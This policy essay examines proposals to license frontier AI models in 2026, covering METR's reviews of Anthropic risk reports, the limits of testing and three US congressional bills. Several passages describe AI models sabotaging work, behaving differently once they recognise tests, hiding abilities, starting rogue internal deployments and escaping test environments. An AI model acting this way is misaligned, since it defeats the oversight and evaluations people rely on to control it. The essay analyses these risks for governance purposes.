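In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The tasks were meant to give a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but they failed to, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on earlier trends and some information from Anthropic as well as the test scores.

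METR had faced a similar difficulty with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the model had reached the top of most autonomy tests, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release.

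Misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is even harder to test for. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. They thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

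Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. But Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) raises similar doubts. It lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

A clean test result proves little about whether a model will sabotage its work. If a model commits no sabotage in 1,000 test opportunities, testers can be 95 percent confident that it would do so in fewer than about 3 cases in 1,000. If people give the model a million comparable tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 3,000 acts of sabotage a day. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, and a model that can detect a test may behave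 differently.

The outcome of a licence application would therefore depend largely on who bears the burden of proof. If the developer had to prove that its model was not misaligned, a regulator that shared the October reviewers' opinion would have to refuse the licence, even though it thought the risk was low. The same regulator would have to grant the licence if it had to prove danger itself, even though it did not trust the methods for finding danger. ControlAI puts the burden on the developer by requiring a safety case. The American version of its plan misstates this rule and, read literally, allows only systems for which nobody can make a robust safety case.

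In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready to write the standard. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' training may only have taught models to do well on the published tests. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence before anyone tries to verify compliance. Her argument is strongest against a licence that depends on a measured level of misalignment.

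This objection has less force against conditions that an inspector can check directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives an example from Anthropic's August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside workers rated the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Nobody could have discovered this by testing a model with its filters on, but an inspector with a list of the company's systems could have asked which ones the filters covered. A regulator could refuse or suspend a licence over a gap like that without settling hard scientific questions. But the gap was in the company's operations, so a condition covering it could just as well apply to the company rather than to a model.

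A regulator would also need legal access to evidence. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its November assessment but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A law could let officials see all the evidence, but if they refused a licence, they might have to defend the decision in court with material the developer regarded as a trade secret.

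### Large companies and inexpert regulators

Critics of licensing argue that it protects the companies that already dominate an industry, as Friedman did about the licensed occupations of his day. An application costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. If preparing one cost $10 million, it would use up a tenth of the budget of a start-up with $100 million and a thousandth of the budget of a company with $10 billion. Some contributors to the 2023 paper worked for large developers, which did nothing to ease this suspicion.

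Anderljung and colleagues accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and they proposed subsidies for smaller organisations and as light a burden as possible. A high threshold also helps, because it exempts companies that can't afford a huge training run. If each chip in the earlier example cost $2 an hour, 10^25 operations would cost about $5.6 million at full speed, and perhaps two or three times as much in practice. A well-funded start-up could afford that. 10^26 operations would cost ten times as much, so the senators' bill would be easier on newcomers than ControlAI's plan, but it would miss more models.

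A regulator also needs people who understand the models. Without them, it has to rely on what developers tell it, and the industry may come to control it. The 2023 paper suggested independent experts, a wide range of interest groups in rule-making, and a waiting period before officials can take jobs in the industry. In ControlAI's American version, licence fees would fund the regulator, as they partly fund the FDA, and scientists from leading universities would advise it. The fees would help with recruitment, which the senators' bill leaves to the Energy Department's existing budget. But expert staff would not by themselves give a regulator a reliable test. METR has specialists and unusually good access, and it still could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5.

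### Models that never reach the market, and models that cannot be recalled

A licence that applies only at release would miss models that developers use only internally. Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which the company had no plans to release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that they plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone knowing.

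The senators' bill only partly covers internal use. Its testing duty begins when a developer takes steps to start a covered training run, so officials could ask for the weights of an unreleased model. But its ban on deployment covers only access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company could give the model to its entire research staff without breaking the ban. Companies' own rules may not restrict internal use either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that one of Anthropic's frameworks has no binding provisions on it. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

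The usual reply is to require a development licence, as the 2023 paper suggested and ControlAI proposes with its training licence. Such a licence covers internal models in principle, but because it is granted before training, it can't take account of what the company later does with the finished model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes regular assessments of a whole company as more promising than checking one model when it goes on sale. Adding such assessments to a training licence would make it much like the company-wide supervision that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend.

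Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so control over them depends on the decision before release. ControlAI's proposed power to delete a dangerous system would not work on copies people had already downloaded. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to update a model's safeguards as users found new ways to improve it, but developers could not do that for those copies either.

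This is a strong argument for requiring a licence before publication, and the senators' bill does count an open-source release as deployment. But the test would have to be stricter than the one for a chatbot. Testers would have to remove the model's refusals and retrain it on specialist material, as an attacker could, then leave a margin for better techniques not yet invented. Some useful models would fail the test. A developer in another country could also publish a similar model without applying for a licence, in which case refusing the first developer would only delay access to the dangerous ability.

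## The United States in 2026: informal holds on releases and three bills

Congress has never required an AI developer to ask permission before releasing a model. But in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration forced one developer to withdraw its models from the public and persuaded another to delay a launch. By December members of Congress had put forward three bills on frontier AI, one of which would turn the administration's practice into a statutory licence.

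### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security and trying to override state safety laws, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), but the announcement changed their attitude.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary scheme for federal agencies to assess frontier models for national security risks. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration.

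Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and on Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, the department acted after researchers found that users could get around the models' safeguards. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that a particular export needs a licence and doesn't require the department to publish a rule first. Mills describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The Biden administration had written such controls in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped them before companies had to comply.

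Export controls can keep a model from Americans. An online service has customers abroad, and American export rules can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export. Anthropic probably had no quick way to separate those users from everybody else.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities, and that the government had asked it to begin with a limited preview. It did not mention a legal order. It had also told officials which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the change "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general release as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, so the hold lasted about twelve days.

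In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework the June order called for, but it declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details.

The restriction on Anthropic did not last, since by November the public could use a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2, but the government stayed involved. In December Hashim and colleagues described approval before release as the administration's current approach, and reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor examines the company, so the administration has moved from holding back single models to asking for something closer to company-wide supervision. The deadline falls one day before Illinois's law starts to require audits.

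### Whether the holds amount to licensing

The restriction on Anthropic comes close to Biber and Ruhl's definition of a permit, since an agency acting under a statute prohibited something and could then allow it by granting a licence. It fits poorly on the role of the courts, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on public comment and court review. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but it probably can't bring the ordinary claim that a decision was arbitrary.

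OpenAI's position was different because it could apparently have launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June without breaking any rule. The arrangement resembled Biber and Ruhl's notice-of-intent system, except that Congress had not created it.

A request can bind a company almost as firmly as an order if the company believes that refusing will bring something worse. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $20 million a day. Waiting twelve days would cost $240 million, while launching anyway and then facing a 60-day restriction from the Commerce Department would cost $1.2 billion. On money alone, the developer should wait if it thinks the chance of that restriction is above one in five. The letter to Anthropic, sent two weeks before OpenAI's preview, made the chance look substantial. The Center for American Progress calls the letter an implicit threat to every future frontier model and concludes that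 the scheme is voluntary "in name only".

The administration's June order treats participation as voluntary, and its clause ruling out licensing only prevents anyone from reading the relevant section as a source of licensing power. The clause leaves the department's existing export powers alone, so the letter to Anthropic probably didn't contradict it.

There is also a fair case for what officials did, because Mythos had serious hacking abilities and waiting for Congress would have taken months at least. The Center accepts that the restriction on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar, but it objects to how this administration makes its decisions.

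Nobody outside the process knows which abilities would lead officials to hold a model back, or which changes to its safeguards would persuade them to clear it. A company therefore can't check its model against the standard before it spends money on a launch. Officials also don't publish reasons for clearing a model. The public never learned what had worried them about GPT-5.6 or whether the problem was fixed during the twelve days, so the next developer had no precedent to follow. A company in OpenAI's position has no decision to appeal, much like a Chinese developer whose filing stalls.

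Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. In the Center's hypothetical examples, the administration could give one political party early access to a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" and exclude the other, or hold back a company while clearing a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The Center also cites a real dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department has been fighting in court since February over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk". An honest official could have restricted Mythos for good reasons during that dispute, but would have had trouble proving they were good without published criteria.

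Published weights are another problem for a system that depends on export law. American export rules generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain, so they work better for models a company runs on its own servers than for models it has released for download. The department would have to act before publication, and under a voluntary scheme it may not learn of the release in time.

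### How the bills reached December

The oldest of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Its lead authors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode state AI laws so broadly. Seven weeks later the two representatives introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill. The online essay *Congress moves at tech pace* called this fast for Congress on any subject.

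The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A month later one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, he wanted to add language on containing models. Obernolte and Trahan sit on the relevant subcommittee, but neither has a leadership role on the full committee, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. That limits their power to get a vote.

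Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

None of these proposals is law, and none is likely to become law in its present form. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then take control of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional investigations of AI companies and advises clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). A company that informally agrees to delay a model might, for example, have to explain to a committee why it released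 the previous one without a delay.

### The FRONTIER Act in July and in December

The July text would require developers above its compute, spending and revenue thresholds to register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor for an annual audit. The section on emergency orders is the bill's response to the summer's events.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" through two successive orders, according to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Issued back to back, the two orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the secretary needed a new finding to renew the suspension.

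Each order would have to state its basis and what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Critics had found these safeguards missing in June.

According to the summary, this section is also the only way any federal official may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If it had been in force in June, the Commerce Department could not have used an export letter to restrict Mythos on those grounds. Officials might have avoided the limit by citing a different reason, such as protecting American technology from foreign rivals. A court would then have had to decide whether that was their actual motive.

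The drawback of these protections is that the secretary could act only after finding a present or impending risk of a catastrophe on the scale that New York's act sets. A test may show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen without showing that any novice is about to try. That danger is real but not clearly "impending". A cautious lawyer might tell the secretary to wait for signs of a plot, and by then the model could have been on sale for months.

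Disobeying an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's ordinary maximum of $1 million a day, and deliberate violations would be crimes. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, $10 million is about 18 percent of a day's revenue. Unlike New York's daily fines, that would be hard to treat as a routine business expense.

The July text in the U.S. House of Representatives would license only independent verification organisations, the private bodies that check the very largest developers. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods and benchmarks for approval. Officials would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the failure, recommended a fix and been ignored.

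The revocation rule matters because developers would choose their own verifiers. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, praised the bill for creating a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could also reward leniency, since a developer that dislikes one verifier's questions can hire another. The threat of losing its licence discourages a verifier from being lenient, but it works only after a failure has come to light, so a verifier could approve weak safeguards for years if nobody exploited them.

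The verifier's test is also less strict than it sounds. Protection is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a verifier expected a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 percent. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model would pass. Many people would refuse that bargain, particularly those who would suffer the disaster without using the model. Both estimates would be very uncertain, and the developer would have supplied much of the evidence for them.

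Under the bill, releasing a model's weights counts as a substantial modification if the release calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that already sells access to the model would then have to publish a new transparency report before or when it publishes the weights. The rule accounts for the change in danger that publication brings, though the report could come out on the same day as the weights.

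Trahan's revision differs most from the July text in its effect on state law. The July text barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, and targeted the laws in California, New York and Illinois. New York might have kept its disclosure statement, because a list of names and addresses is hardly a report on catastrophic risk, but it would probably have lost the accompanying safety duties. The revised bill, like the other two proposals, leaves stronger state laws in force. Hashim and colleagues call that a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

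The revision otherwise seems to keep the general design, with a regulator in the Commerce Department, private verifiers and a government power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The July text didn't set a standard for models either. Under it, officials would have had 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the verifiers would have judged the results.

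### The MONITOR Act: approval before release

Schiff's bill would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. This reverses the default in the FRONTIER Act, under which a developer may release a model unless the secretary intervenes. Under MONITOR, the secretary would not have to find that a disaster was impending, and a developer whose evidence was inconclusive would have to wait.

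Private verification organisations would carry out the evaluations, as under the FRONTIER Act. In September Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that legislation should require them everywhere. Officials who don't test a model themselves would have to rely largely on the verifiers' reports when making their decision. Unlike in New York, they would at least have a reason to read those reports before the launch.

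An approval requirement also creates a penalty that grows with the developer's revenue. If a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would have earned a fifth of it from a refused model, the refusal would cost about $11 million a day. This is slightly more than the FRONTIER Act's maximum daily penalty for defying an emergency order, and officials wouldn't have to prove any wrongdoing. For the same reason, developers will care more about delay under MONITOR than under the other bills.

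A separate register adds little to a scheme like this, because developers identify themselves when they apply, and any that don't apply can't lawfully release their models. But the approval rule doesn't cover models that a developer keeps for its own staff. With a list of companies training large models, officials would know which companies to ask about those.

### The SAFE AI Act: evaluators inside the company

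Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them to customers or their own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also includes safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties, but gives no amounts for the penalties. Maloy, of Utah, is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills. She argued that companies should have to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, and that Utah should be free to set its own safeguards.

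If the government does the testing directly, most of it would fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. This would take a modest number of testers. If five developers each deploy six models a year and each evaluation takes six people eight weeks, the 30 evaluations would take 1,440 person-weeks, or about 30 full-time staff. That number would rise quickly if evaluators also had to test each internal version, and people able to do this work can earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting. Government employees who work beside a company's engineers every day may also come to share the engineers' views, which is why bank regulators often rotate their examiners.

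The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an agent escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network, as several did in 2026, the victim could claim compensation from the developer without waiting for a regulator to act. This would cover harms far below the $1 billion threshold in the FRONTIER Act. It would work less well for the worst cases, since a developer with $50 billion in assets can't pay for $1 trillion of damage.

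Another provision, which has no equivalent in the other bills, would let CAISI require companies to set and respect limits on how fast their models' abilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. These requirements have to apply to the company rather than to a single model, because growth is measured between successive models and the oversight covers the company's research as a whole. Only a specialist could enforce them, because an inspector would have to decide, for example, whether a person who approves 500 AI-written experiments in an afternoon is overseeing them.

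The act's biggest weakness is its late start. The secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, the main duties would begin in September 2028. At the recent rate of growth in training compute, the largest run by then would be eight times the size of the largest at signing. CAISI would need the delay to write standards and hire evaluators. The July FRONTIER Act was quicker, giving large developers a year to publish frameworks and complete their first audits, but it required much less.

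The table compares the July FRONTIER text with the three proposals as they stood in early December.

| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Licensed private verifiers, for the very largest developers | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government staff inside companies |
| Safety standard | Minimum content for frameworks, and benefits must outweigh risk | No binding federal standard | Government approval of each advanced model | Standards set by the government |
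| How the government can block a model | Emergency order | A power to block dangerous models | Withholding approval | Blocking release, or an emergency order |
| Stronger state laws | Mostly overridden on catastrophic risk | Kept | Kept | Kept |

### Adequate or only published

CSIS sees a consensus forming around the state laws' approach to safety frameworks, a marked change from 2023, when OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models. The federal proposals differ on whether someone other than the developer must also assess the framework's quality.

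A developer's framework might treat a model as safe unless it can design a biological weapon with no human help. A model that greatly speeds up a trained biologist's work on such a weapon would pass. The developer would comply with New York law as long as it published that rule and followed it. The July FRONTIER Act would change that only for the very largest developers, which would need a verifier as well as an auditor. MONITOR would give officials a chance to refuse the model itself. Under the SAFE AI draft, the model would have to meet the government's standard as well as the developer's own.

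Anthropic's proposal leaves more to the developer. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that the company had been pitching to lawmakers, and Anthropic confirmed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its frontier models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

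The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's controls. An evaluator might well criticise the biology rule in the example above, but without an imminent risk, the government could not block the model. The draft would also override some state laws.

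The July FRONTIER Act would license evaluators rather than just register them. A verifier would have to prove its independence and methods before starting work, and would lose its licence for serious failures. A register, if it works like the others described so far, would mostly give the department a list of evaluators. Weak evaluators could sign up as easily as good ones, and developers would be free to choose the weak ones.

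In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model. That is plausible, because the Commerce Department's export powers don't depend on 50 expected casualties. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting those powers, which were used against it in June. But the limits it proposes are also a version of what the administration's critics asked for, a published test that a company can contest in court. A test narrow enough to prevent abuse will also let some dangerous models through, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power has the same problem to a lesser degree.

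Adequacy can be made binding only if someone is able to judge it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a blueprint that would require CAISI to assess frontier models. It warns that this requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity, and that the agency would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The blueprint relied on private assessors, a profession that would have to grow almost from nothing. The Institute thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

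The Institute also argues that liability for severe harm, with no general exemption for companies that follow the rules, would give the other duties consequences. The blueprint stated this as a principle and left the workable standard for later. Liability could supply some of the pressure that a weak framework rule lacks, because a company that had adopted the biology rule above would have to defend it in court after an attack. Exempting developers that comply with their published frameworks would remove that pressure and reward those that had promised the least.
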